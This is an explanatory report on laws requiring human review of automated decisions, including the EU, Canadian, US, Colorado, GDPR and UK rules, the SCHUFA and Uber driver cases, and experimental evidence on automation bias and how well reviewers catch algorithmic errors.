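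The EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024 covers people who drive, deliver or do other work through an app, including the self-employed. A human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account or contract, and any other decision that harms the worker as much. Member states have until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. The directive has no express exception for emergencies, so a platform needs someone on duty to suspend a driver if a passenger reports an assault at three in the morning.

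The directive also requires platforms to have enough staff to oversee their automated systems, with the competence, training and authority to override decisions. Platforms may not dismiss, discipline or otherwise mistreat these staff for doing that job. The AI Act's oversight provisions contain no such protection, although employees whose overrides cost the company money have a reason to stop overriding. Workers must receive written reasons for a suspension or termination no later than the day it takes effect. They can then ask for a review, and the platform must respond within two weeks. Breaches can bring fines up to the GDPR's higher ceiling of €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover.

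### Government agencies in Canada and the United States

Canada requires more human involvement when a decision's effects are more serious. The Treasury Board's Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers systems that federal departments use to make administrative decisions or help officials make them. Before launching a system, the department completes a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which assigns the system to one of four levels. At levels I and II, where effects are minor or moderate and probably reversible, the system may decide without direct human involvement. At levels III and IV, where effects are serious and hard or impossible to reverse, humans must take part at defined points and a human must make the final decision.

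The grading concentrates reviewers where errors do most damage, but it depends heavily on the score. A system with up to 25% of the maximum impact score is at level I, and each further quarter adds a level. If the department has done enough to reduce the risk, the assessment deducts 15%. A system that starts at 52%, just inside level III, can therefore drop to level II and lose its human decision-maker because the department has good documentation and has consulted the right experts. Reversibility is also a matter of judgement. A department can pay a wrongly refused benefit later, with arrears, but the claimant may have lost her flat by then and be unable to get it back.

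If a department breaks the directive, the Treasury Board can take any measures it considers appropriate under Canada's financial administration law. The directive sets no specific penalty and relies mainly on one part of government to discipline another.

In April 2025, the White House Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21 to US federal agencies. It replaced guidance from the Biden administration but kept a set of minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal or similarly significant effect on rights or safety. An agency cannot avoid this classification merely by having an official oversee the decision, though it could still argue that the output was only one consideration among several.

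The memorandum requires agencies to test high-impact systems before deployment, monitor them, train their operators and provide suitable human oversight, with a fail-safe where practicable. People affected by a decision should have access to timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate. The memorandum does not require a human to make the final decision. Agencies had a year to comply and must stop using any high-impact system that does not meet the requirements. That is a stronger sanction than a fine paid out of public funds. However, an agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement in writing if meeting it would increase the overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. A claimant whose claim is refused cannot enforce the memorandum by itself in court.

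### Colorado from 2027

Colorado's new AI law does not require a human to act before an automated decision. It replaces a broad 2024 law that never took effect. The governor signed the new law on 14 May 2026, and it applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by Elon Musk's x.AI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). After an adverse outcome in areas such as lending, housing, employment or public benefits, people can request "meaningful human review" and reconsideration, but only "to the extent commercially reasonable". A company could try to use those words to refuse expensive reviews.

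Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, a person has the right to a review if the system's output was more than a trivial factor in the decision and affected the outcome, for instance by ranking or scoring them. The decision need not have been solely automated, so the person keeps this right even if an official takes the final decision, whereas they might lose it under Article 22 of the GDPR. Tools that only summarise or organise information for a human are exempt, much as they may be under Article 6(3) of the AI Act.

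The law defines the review in unusual detail. The reviewer must be trained, have authority to approve, modify or override the decision, and consider the available relevant primary evidence. They also need enough information to understand the system's purpose, its limitations and the main factors behind the output. The reviewer must also be someone who "does not default to the system output". This comes closer than Article 14 to describing what a good reviewer does, but it will be hard to prove that a reviewer meets this requirement, because one who always agrees with the system may be deferring to it, or the system may always have been right.

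The law has wide exemptions. It excludes activities relating to fraud-prevention technology, so an agency might argue that the claimant's score of 87 falls outside the law. Most healthcare organisations are exempt except as employers, and insurers that follow the state's separate rules on algorithms count as compliant in their insurance business. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, usually after giving the organisation 60 days to fix the problem, and individuals get no new right to sue.

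### The rules side by side

| Rule | Who must act | Before or after the decision | Powers of the human | On breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Provider and deployer | While the system is in use, so either | Disregard, override or reverse an output; stop the system | Fines up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| AI Act, biometric identification | Deployer, through two people | Before acting on a match | Confirm or reject the match | As above |
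| California, medical necessity | Health insurer, through a clinician | Before any denial, delay or change of care | Decide whether the care is necessary | Penalties; a wilful breach by a health plan is a crime |
| EU Platform Work Directive | Platform | Before suspension or termination, with review afterwards on request | Take the decision; override the system | Fines up to €20 million or 4% of turnover |
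| Canada's directive | Federal department | Before, at levels III and IV | Make the final decision | Measures chosen by the Treasury Board |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | Federal agency | Oversight during use; review and appeal afterwards where appropriate | Intervene; reconsider on appeal | The agency must stop using the system, unless it has a waiver |
| Colorado, from 2027 | Deployer | After an adverse outcome, on request | Approve, modify or override | Action by the attorney general, usually after 60 days to cure |

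## When does human involvement count as real review?

Human involvement counts as real review if a person with the authority, skill and information to change the outcome examines the individual case before the decision takes effect. British and European regulators broadly agree on this, but they have not settled how heavily the reviewer may rely on the machine, or what evidence an organisation must produce to prove that its reviewer did more than approve the machine's output.

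Article 22 of the GDPR does not cover a decision in which a human had a meaningful part, so organisations have a reason to claim more human involvement than they can prove. If confirming a refusal were enough, one official who confirmed 300 a day would take all 300 outside the article. The European data protection authorities foresaw this in their 2018 guidelines, writing that an organisation cannot avoid the article "by fabricating human involvement". The Dutch regulator quotes them in a consultation paper, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025).

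### The SCHUFA case

The leading judgment concerns a woman known as OQ. A lender refused her a loan after receiving negative information about her from the credit agency SCHUFA, which scores people on how likely they are to repay. OQ asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and told it to erase entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA disclosed her score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers decided whether to sign a contract.

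OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse, who rejected the complaint in 2020. She appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice of the European Union whether a score can itself be a solely automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice ruled that it can.

The Court read "decision" in Article 22 broadly enough to include the result of a credit calculation. Everyone agreed that SCHUFA's scoring was automated profiling, so the Court accepted that the decision was based solely on automated processing. It then relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". The Court concluded that a score with such a "determining role" significantly affected the applicant, regardless of who signed the refusal.

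Under this reasoning, the agency makes the decision rather than the bank. The Court asked whether a human had taken part in calculating the score, and the bank's loan officer had not. The officer's conduct mattered only as evidence of how much the score affected OQ. Having a bank employee sign every refusal therefore does not protect the agency.

The Court was worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank counted as making a decision, OQ could not demand an explanation from SCHUFA. She could demand one from the bank, but the bank generally would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The Court also saw a risk that firms would circumvent Article 22 by treating the score as mere preparation. Under the judgment, the article prohibits scoring that lenders draw on strongly, unless one of its exceptions applies. The Wiesbaden judges seriously doubted that German law on credit scoring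 provided an exception, and the Court left that question to them.

### How much reliance is too much?

The Court did not set a threshold for drawing "strongly" on a score. Refusal in almost all cases was enough, but lenders do not know whether refusal in 80% or 60% of cases would also be enough.

A percentage is also a poor measure of how much a reviewer relies on a score. Suppose two loan officers at a bank each refuse 95 of every 100 applicants with low scores. One refuses them because of the score, while the other reads all 100 sets of accounts and independently finds 95 bad risks. The judgment does not explain how a court should tell the two officers apart.

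It is also unclear how far the ruling applies to an organisation that calculates its own scores. The Court stressed that OQ's case involved three parties. If a benefits agency both produces the claimant's fraud score of 87 and refuses her claim, she can ask the agency about both, so much of the gap disappears. However, the agency would still be tempted to call the score preparatory.

In the Netherlands this uncertainty has become a political dispute. In a document of the Staten-Generaal, the national parliament, the government interpreted the judgment broadly, saying that a decision is automated if its outcome mainly depends on an automatically generated probability, even if a human takes the final step. But the regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2024), had advised that public bodies may, without specific legislation, use automated risk scores to select people for checks, provided that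 they first investigate and prevent discrimination and that a human then meaningfully reviews each case. Under that advice, the agency could use the score of 87 to choose which file an official investigates, but could not refuse the claim because of it.

The legal scholar Fatma Çapkurt examined the advice in light of Article 22, and members of parliament asked two state secretaries, Van Marum and Struycken (2025), about her article. A difficulty with the advice is that selection can do harm before any review begins. If the agency freezes the claimant's payments while it investigates, the score has already left her without money for rent.

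### The UK regulator's draft test

*What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance of 31 March from the UK regulator, the ICO, proposes criteria for applying the statutory test of meaningful human involvement. The human should review the decision while the review can still affect it, be able to influence the outcome, and have the discretion and authority to alter it. They should also be trained well enough to understand the system's logic, outputs, limits and risks, and should take into account the relevant data and factors behind the decision.

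The review must come before the organisation applies the decision. In one of the ICO's examples, a bank automatically decides whether to offer a customer a higher credit limit, and staff look at a case only if the customer challenges the outcome. That decision is still solely automated, even though the later review can give the customer a remedy.

The human must also meet the criteria in every case. Spot checks are not enough, because nobody looks at the cases outside the sample. If an agency refuses two people on the same day, they may therefore have different rights, depending on whose file an official opened. Neither person can tell whether an official opened their file, which is a good reason for the ICO's advice that organisations record how the human took part.

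People who design a system or enter its data do not count as reviewers, because they do not consider the particular outcome. But the ICO also accepts that a system may make no decision of its own if it only applies a simple rule set by a human, such as which payment cards a shop accepts. These positions are compatible only if applying a rule can be distinguished in practice from evaluating a person. A firm that wants to avoid being covered by the law could describe a complex score as a long list of rules.

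The consultation on the draft closed on 29 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Information Commissioner's Office closes consultation on guidance on automated decision-making including profiling*. The ICO's guidance was still a draft in June.

### What the reviewer has to look at

The European guidelines of 2018 also require oversight to be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019), a law firm's summary of European and British advice from that period, adds that reviewers must not "routinely" apply the system's recommendation. Under the British draft, the reviewer has to consider the data and factors "on which the decision was based", while the European guidelines call for considering all the relevant data, which may include facts that the system never received.

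Two similar examples show why the wording matters. The ICO accepts human involvement as meaningful when a clocking-in system flags an employee as repeatedly late and a manager reviews the data before issuing a warning. The Dutch regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, describes an algorithm that flags a warehouse worker for clocking in later than colleagues, and a human assessor who notices that the worker had a dentist's appointment. It warns that the decision may still count as solely automated if assessors have no room to decide whether such extra information matters. An official who checked every input to the fraud score but never learned of the flood could plausibly pass the British test as worded, but would find it harder to pass the Dutch one.

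Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens is also more concerned with whether reviewers can use their authority in practice. It gives the example of a manager who receives an alert about an underperforming employee and immediately sees that the software has linked it to the wrong person, but has not been told how to correct the system. Even with full formal authority, the manager may be unable to stop the mistake. The paper cites an Austrian court that required an organisation to train its staff so that they would not accept an algorithm's results uncritically. Digital Government's *Practical guidelines for algorithmic decision-making* (2025) reports that the regulator published its final guidelines in July 2025, after the consultation.

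California's privacy regulations, whose rules on automated decisions bind businesses from January 2027, set three conditions for human involvement. The person must know how to interpret and use the technology's output, must analyse it together with any other relevant information, and must have authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis. If all three conditions are met, the rules on automated decisions do not apply. An earlier draft would also have covered technology whose output was a key factor in a human's decision, but the state's privacy agency dropped that part. A lender whose staff study each file but still follow the score in nearly every case may therefore fall outside California's rules, while SCHUFA's scoring falls within Article 22 of the GDPR.

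### The Uber and Ola drivers

Dutch judges have had to decide whether Uber's employees meaningfully reviewed its decisions to deactivate the accounts of four drivers for alleged fraud, which its software had helped to detect. According to WageIndicator's *March 2021*, a summary of the first ruling, Uber deactivated a driver only after two employees of its risk team had agreed. The judge accepted that this was human intervention, so the decisions were not solely automated.

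The Amsterdam Court of Appeal took the opposite view in April 2023. Uber maintained that members of its risk team in Kraków had manually investigated each case. The court found that Uber had not shown this to be much more than "a purely symbolic act", according to WageIndicator's *April 2023* entry on the appeal. The court had no examples or figures for drivers whom the team had contacted after a temporary block and whose cases it had then decided based on a conversation. The law firm BDK Advokati reports in *Uber judgment* that three of the four drivers had received messages with no specific details of what they had done wrong.

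The judge in 2021 relied on the number of people and the procedure they followed, while the appeal judges wanted evidence of what those people had done. The appeal judges' approach is better because agreement between two employees is reassuring only if each investigates the case, and they would also agree if both accepted whatever the software flagged.

The drivers also asked for an explanation. Their right to one depended partly on the decisions being solely automated, so if Uber's claim of human review had succeeded, the company could have withheld its reasons as well. On the same day, the court ruled on a case against Ola, another ride-hailing company. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023* entry on that case, the drivers wanted Ola to explain their "fraud probability score", their "earning profile" and how it allocated journeys. *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023) reports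 that the court largely granted the drivers' requests for information from both companies.

In August 2026 the Dutch regulator fined Uber €824,990,000 over other deactivations. The French regulator CNIL's announcement, *Automated decisions* (2026), attributes the fine to a "complete absence of human intervention". The fine covers temporary deactivations for suspected fraud, and temporary and permanent ones for low customer ratings. Uber plans to appeal, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. The company says it never automated permanent deactivations, that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, and that it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021.

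If the fine is upheld, that will confirm that a temporary block can be a decision in its own right. A driver stops earning as soon as the account is blocked, so a human who examines the case two days later reviews only whether to restore income that was cut off without human review.

### A recruiter with 200 applicants

Suppose a recruiter receives 200 applications for one job, and software ranks them. She opens the top 20, reads the CVs and answers, and invites six people to interview. She then selects the 180 applications she hasn't opened and clicks "reject".

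Her decisions about the top 20 probably include meaningful review, if she is free to disagree with the ranking and understands how the software produces it. The 180 rejections almost certainly do not include meaningful review. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, part of its work on recruitment, describes a very similar case, in which a manager studies the candidates a tool has marked green but only glances at those marked red before rejecting them. The ICO regards the red candidates' rejections as rubber-stamped and solely automated, even though the manager could open every candidate's answers and had been trained to review all the scores.

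The recruiter could object that she did compare the candidates, because choosing six people for interview means rejecting the others. This argument has some force for the person ranked 21st, whose file she might have read if the top 20 had disappointed her. It has very little for the person ranked 150th, because nothing she was likely to find in the first 20 files would have led her that far down the list.

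She does no better under the other tests. She had authority over the 180 but examined none of the relevant data about them, so her approval was a token gesture under the European guidelines. She also did not analyse their applications, which California requires. If one of them sued, a court that followed the Amsterdam judges would look for evidence that she had investigated, and the only evidence would be a single click. Under the SCHUFA ruling, the ranking itself could be a decision, because it determined the result for all 180. It is less certain that the software company would be responsible for that decision, because SCHUFA ran its scoring for its own purposes, whereas a vendor may rank candidates only on the employer's instructions.

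The recruiter could read the other 180 applications, which would take 12 hours at four minutes each. She could instead check ten of them at random, but the other 170 rejections would remain automated. If nine of the 180 applicants deserved an interview, a random check of ten would miss all nine about 59% of the time. She could still learn something about the software's quality from the sample. She might also begin with a fixed requirement, such as a driving licence for a driving job, since the ICO accepts that employers may use algorithms to filter on specific criteria they set in advance.

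Her last option is to admit that the rejections are automated. In the UK she could then apply the Article 22C safeguards and review only the applicants who ask. If 18 of the 180 asked, reading their applications would take 72 minutes. The ICO lets employers choose between this and reviewing everyone. In the EU she would also need one of the exceptions in Article 22, and with only 200 applications she would have a weak case that automation is necessary.

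### Can anyone show that a reviewer was thinking?

A sceptic might say that none of these criteria captures what matters, because an official can have authority, training and the complete file, keep the file open for ten minutes, and still not think about the case. If "meaningful" describes her state of mind, no regulator can check whether her review was meaningful.

However, courts routinely infer states of mind from conduct, and reviewers leave evidence of how they worked. An official who confirms 300 refusals in a working day of seven and a half hours has 90 seconds for each. If a file takes six minutes to read, she can have read at most 75 of them. Timing is better evidence that review did not happen than that it did, since a slow official may still be inattentive. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens sets no minimum review time because the time needed depends on the decision, but it suggests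 that organisations measure how long their assessors take and ask whether they have daily targets.

Written reasons help show that a review was real if they are specific to the case. "Score confirmed after review" could appear on every file, but a note that the claimant moved three times because of a flood shows that someone found a fact the system did not have.

The override rate is easy to collect but can mislead, because it doesn't show whether reviewers' changes were correct. Suppose 5 of a system's 100 outputs are wrong. One reviewer corrects four of the wrong outputs, leaving one error. Another changes four correct outputs to wrong ones, leaving nine errors. Both have an override rate of 4%. A rate of zero over thousands of cases is more suspicious, but even that may be right if the system is very accurate. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens sensibly treats the rate as a starting point for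 investigation. Making it a target would be harmful, because reviewers could meet it by changing decisions at random.

Planted errors give stronger evidence of whether a review is real. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens proposes a kind of mystery shopping, in which the organisation inserts misleading data or outputs and checks whether the assessor detects them. Because the organisation knows the right answer, it can calculate the share of errors that assessors catch. It can also mix in people whom the algorithm did not select, so that assessors cannot assume that every file deserves suspicion. But the method only tests for errors that somebody thought to plant. A relevant fact that the form has no room for is much harder to simulate than a misplaced comma that multiplies a claimant's income.

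A good catch rate measures a reviewer's general performance, so it does not prove that she read a particular claimant's file. The claimant needs the record of her own case, which the organisation holds. The sceptic's objection would be very damaging if the claimant had to prove that the official was not thinking. But under the GDPR the organisation must be able to demonstrate its own compliance, and Uber lost its appeal case on human review for lack of evidence. A firm whose staff reviewed every case carefully but kept no records could lose in the same way. That would be harsh, but it gives other firms a reason to keep records.

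## Do reviewers catch the system's mistakes in controlled studies?

In controlled studies, people who review a system's output usually miss many of its errors and change some outputs that were right. Most experiments on decisions have found that a person and an AI system together do worse than the better of the two alone. The main exception is people who are better at the task than the system, who often improve on its results.

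### When review reduces errors

Suppose a system errs in a share e of cases, and its reviewer has a catch rate of c and a false override rate of f. Out of all cases, she fixes a share e × c and spoils a share (1 − e) × f. Review therefore reduces errors only if

e × c > (1 − e) × f

If a system makes 10,000 decisions with an error rate (e) of 5%, it gets 500 wrong and 9,500 right. A reviewer who corrects 40% of the wrong decisions (c) and mistakenly overrides 3% of the right ones (f) fixes 200 errors and adds 285, so the total rises from 500 to 585. At that false override rate, she would have to catch more than 57% of the system's errors to reduce the total.

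The more accurate the system, the harder it is for a reviewer to correct more decisions than she spoils. If the system erred in 20% of cases, a reviewer who wrongly changed 3% of its correct decisions would need to catch only 12% of its errors to break even. If it erred in 1%, the same reviewer would do harm overall even if she caught every error, because in 10,000 decisions she would correct 100 and spoil 297.

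For yes-or-no decisions, the condition is met when more than half of the reviewer's overrides are corrections. In the example, she makes 485 overrides, and 41% of them are corrections. An organisation can therefore estimate whether its reviewers are helping by re-examining a sample of the cases they changed, without having to find the errors they missed.

The condition treats all errors as equally harmful, which they seldom are. If all 10,000 decisions are refusals of benefits, the reviewer gets 200 people the money they were owed and wrongly pays 285 others. The review is still worthwhile if a wrong refusal does at least one and a half times as much harm as a wrong payment. A legislator who cares mostly about people losing their homes could reasonably accept more errors in total.

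Measuring whether reviewers catch mistakes assumes that somebody knows the right answer. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that oversight under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers fundamental rights as well as accuracy, and asks whether an overseer in a hiring case would be bound by the provider's idea of fairness. If the provider and the employer define fairness differently, the same override could be a correction under one definition and a mistake under the other. Experimenters mostly avoid this problem by choosing tasks with answers they can check.

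### Automation bias and undue distrust

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error, according to the summary of older research in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on language models that audit software. An official makes an error of commission if she refuses the claim because the score is 87, although the payroll records in front of her show a single employer. She makes an error of omission if she misses another claimant's invented child because the system gave that claimant a score of 12. Requiring officials to review refusals does not prevent such omissions, because nobody opens the files with low scores.

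People can also distrust a machine too much, which researchers call algorithm aversion. False alarms are a common cause. An official who has investigated twenty claimants with high fraud scores and found them all honest may well ignore the next high score, even if it is right.

Automation bias lowers the catch rate, while undue distrust raises the false override rate. A reviewer who accepts everything leaves the system's 500 errors in place but adds none, so her review neither helps nor harms. Automation bias does harm relative to having an official decide without the system. If a reviewer would have decided correctly alone but changed her mind because of the score, the system has caused the error. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology study, describes a measure based on this comparison, which counts the cases where someone judges correctly at first and then switches to the system's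 wrong answer.

The evidence that overwork causes automation bias is mixed. Research has mostly linked the bias to multitasking, but *Stuck on Suggestions* notes that it also occurs when people have a single task, and that findings on time pressure conflict. The difficulty of checking the output may matter more. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people annotated data with suggestions labelled as coming from an AI system. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort, and also when they had a more favourable attitude to AI. Software that lets officials confirm a decision with one click but requires a written justification for every override creates the same obstacle.

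Reviewers of a reliable system face a different difficulty, because they have good reason to trust it and little practice in recognising its failures. An official who checks 300 cases a day will see 15 errors if the system is wrong 5% of the time, but only about one every three days if it is wrong 0.1% of the time. An unreliable system gives her more practice, but she may learn to ignore it after repeated false alarms.

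### A hundred experiments on people and AI

The broadest evidence comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people and the AI performed separately and together. In more than 95% of the arrangements, a human made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, which is roughly the position of a reviewer who must approve or change a recommendation.

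Combinations of people and automated systems performed 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, a medium to large effect. But they performed 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. That gap was 0.27 standard deviations for tasks in which participants chose between fixed options, as a loan officer does.

These averages combine two situations with very different results. When the AI was better than people alone, adding a person tended to make the result worse than the AI alone, by 0.54. When people alone were better than the AI, the combination tended to beat both, by 0.46, but these are the cases with the least reason to automate.

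One experiment in the sample shows the contrast. It used the same interface and pool of participants for two tasks, and the AI was right 73% of the time in both. When asked to spot fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so the error rate was 31% with people involved and 27% for the AI alone. People who cannot recognise a fake review have no obvious way to tell when the AI has misjudged one. When asked to classify pictures of birds, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. They must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's wrong answers to reduce the error rate from 27% to 10%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust their own answer.

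The results varied enormously between experiments, and much of the variation remains unexplained. Vaccaro and colleagues found no sign that journals had preferred particular results, and they argue such a preference would probably have favoured successful combinations. They do not conclude that combining people and AI is a bad idea. Only three experiments gave the human and the AI separate parts of the task in advance, and these showed a small gain that may have been due to chance.

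Green (2022) is more pessimistic in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, based on experiments on risk scores, including some he ran with Yiling Chen. In these experiments, algorithmic advice could make people's predictions more accurate, but people were typically wrong when they departed from the advice, and they showed racial bias in how they used it. In other simulated cases, judges, law students and laypeople who saw a risk score gave risk more weight relative to other considerations. The condition for review does not capture this last effect, because a judge can correctly assess how dangerous a defendant is and still give that danger too much weight.

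### Radiologists given wrong suggestions

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, regards an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues as the clearest estimate of how well radiologists resist bad advice. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. They saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated them. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to make the product seem credible. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong.

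Even the most experienced readers gave the correct rating less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The last column of the table applies the error condition to the 40 later images, assuming the readers' average rates held for them. Without any reader, 12 of the 40 ratings would be wrong.

| Readers' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Wrong ratings out of 40 after review |
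|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% | 15.3 |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 14.3 |
| Great | 82.3% | 45.5% | 11.5 |

By this calculation, only the most experienced group improves on the suggestions, and the improvement is slight. All three groups also changed roughly a fifth of the correct ratings, so excessive trust was not their only problem. However, some of those changes may have moved a rating by a single step, with little consequence for the patient. The suggestions were also wrong 30% of the time, and a hospital probably would not keep a product with that error rate.

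Wrong AI advice did less harm in the experiment reported in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*. Participants interpreted X-ray examinations, saw the AI's yes-or-no verdict with a heatmap of the relevant area, and could then change their answers. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points where the AI was right and fell by 4.8 where it was wrong. At those rates, the AI improves a reader's overall accuracy as long as it is right more than about 26% of the time. The students lost 9.6 points where the AI was wrong, so it would have to be right more than about 42% of the time to improve their overall accuracy.

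The AI raised the students' overall accuracy by 4.4 points but lowered their accuracy on examinations that showed disease by 3.4 points. Missing disease is usually the more harmful kind of error, and a hospital that measured only overall accuracy would not detect the decline.

Following a machine's advice is not always a sign of automation bias. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* asked radiology residents why they had revised their assessments after seeing AI output. When they changed a rating, they were about as likely to say that the AI had drawn their attention to something they had overlooked as to say that they trusted it more than themselves. When they kept the rating and only became more confident, the main reason they gave was trust in the AI. That is more worrying, because a resident who has become more confident in a rating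 has less reason to check it again.

### Overseers warned that a system discriminates

Legislators also expect reviewers to stop discrimination. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested this with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). Each professional made 12 choices between pairs of applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers against the clock or decided how much of a loan to repay, so the experimenters could pay each professional according to how a chosen applicant had performed.

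About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third were given a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. The rest were given a "generic" AI that took both into account, strongly favouring men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The experimenters told this last group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate, and showed them how much weight it gave each characteristic.

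The warning made no measurable difference, since the professionals followed the generic AI as often as the fair one. Without an AI, they somewhat favoured women. With the fair AI they no longer did, and the generic AI led them to discriminate against both women and Italians. Professionals who already favoured a particular type of applicant continued to do so to the same extent with either AI.

The professionals often went against the AI's advice. Even when it graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more if they had always followed the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. The professionals ignored much of the AI's useful advice but still adopted its bias toward men, so a low rate of agreement with a system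 is not evidence that reviewers are filtering out its biases.

EU Policy Lab (2025), part of the Commission, concludes from the experiment that human oversight alone is insufficient to prevent discrimination. That conclusion is fair, but the incentives may have contributed to the result. The professionals earned money for picking a good performer and nothing for being fair, and the generic AI predicted performance more accurately. Someone who understood the warning could still have had a reason to disregard it. A bank's loan officers may be in a similar position. In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, people saw their role as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI and complained that they never learned whether decisions had turned out well.

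Other experiments found less deference to machines as such. In one pair of studies on public-sector decisions, participants read a prediction about a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence. They did not follow it more readily when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert. But they were more inclined to accept a prediction of poor performance, whatever its source, if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. A reviewer with this bias is less likely to catch the system's error when it has been unfair to a claimant from such a minority.

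### Explanations, training and deciding first

The most popular remedy is to explain the system's recommendations to reviewers. In the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues analysed, neither explanations nor the AI's stated confidence made a significant difference on average. Green reports that explanations can increase people's trust in wrong recommendations, and have done so even when they were unrelated to how the algorithm worked.

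Explanations seem to help when they make the output easy to check. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which explanations reduced over-reliance if verifying the AI's answer took little effort compared with solving the task from scratch. For the claimant with the score of 87, an explanation that "employment stability" contributed 31 points would give the official nothing to verify. If the screen instead showed the two employer records side by side, the official could see within seconds that they had the same address, though she would not learn about the flood from either display.

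*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports a more encouraging result. In this experiment on parole decisions, explanations concerned with fairness led to fairer decisions. The cases covered all combinations of the variables, and participants saw them in random order, so an unusual set of prisoners is unlikely to have produced the effect. The result may be compatible with the older findings, most of which concern accuracy, because a parole board could treat similar prisoners more equally without getting better at predicting who will reoffend.

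Training and warnings have been less effective. Green reports that automation bias has persisted even after people were trained and explicitly told to verify the system's output. Practice may not help either. In an experiment reported by researchers in The Parliament Magazine, people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations over several rounds, even with an explanation of how the algorithm worked. These findings cast doubt on how much the part of Article 14 that concerns awareness of automation bias can help.

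Asking people to decide before they see the system's answer has more support. *Trusting the Tool* lists it among the measures that reduce over-reliance. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) used this order to compare people at the US Military Academy at West Point with the general public. Participants made an identification, received advice, and could then change their answer. They followed wrong advice that contradicted their first answer in 3.9% to 9.0% of cases, depending on the group. These rates are far below the radiologists', but the tasks differ too much to credit the order alone. The experiment measured only errors of commission, so participants might still have missed things that the AI failed to mention.

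An official who must reach her own view on each claim before she sees the score also does nearly all the work that the system was supposed to save. An agency could require this only for serious decisions or a random sample, but then most claimants' reviewers would still see the score before forming a view.

### Advice from language models

Most of this research used systems that produce a score, a label or a recommendation. Language models can also write a fluent page explaining why a claim looks suspicious. *Augmentation or erosion?* considers it plausible that such confident prose makes automation bias more likely, but none of the studies it identified tested this directly. Two other sources offer indirect evidence. *Trusting the Tool* cites recent work on office tasks in which people given fluent assistance from a language model felt they understood a great deal but learned the least.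 The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which people who wrote with a chatbot's help shifted towards its suggestions, both in the opinions they wrote and in the opinions they held.

A written summary could also make omissions harder to notice. An official who sees only the number 87 knows that she has not read the file. If she reads a well-organised page on the claimant's moves and employers, she may feel that she has read the file and not wonder whether the page left something out.

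Better models might reduce the need for review, but they would also make it harder for a reviewer to help. If the pattern Vaccaro and colleagues found still holds, adding a person to a system that outperforms her will usually lower accuracy. But their sample ends in June 2023, and a person who can question a model and ask for its sources might do better than one who can only accept or reject its answer.

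### What laboratory tasks leave out

Many experiments used students or people recruited online for small payments. These participants had little to lose from a wrong answer and usually couldn't find out more than the screen showed. A benefits official can phone the claimant and learn, for example, about a flood. Experiments may therefore underestimate what a well-supported reviewer could catch, particularly when the relevant fact is missing from the data.

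Other differences make reviewers look better in experiments than they would be at work. A session lasts perhaps an hour, which is too short to reproduce the boredom of checking the same kind of refusal for three years. Participants know that somebody is studying their judgement, and they do not have to clear 300 cases a day or explain why their overrides have cost the agency money. Experimenters also tend to include far more errors than a working system would produce, because 40 mammograms with a 1% error rate would probably contain none. A radiologist who sees 12 wrong suggestions in 40 cases has many more chances to become suspicious than one who sees a wrong suggestion every few days.

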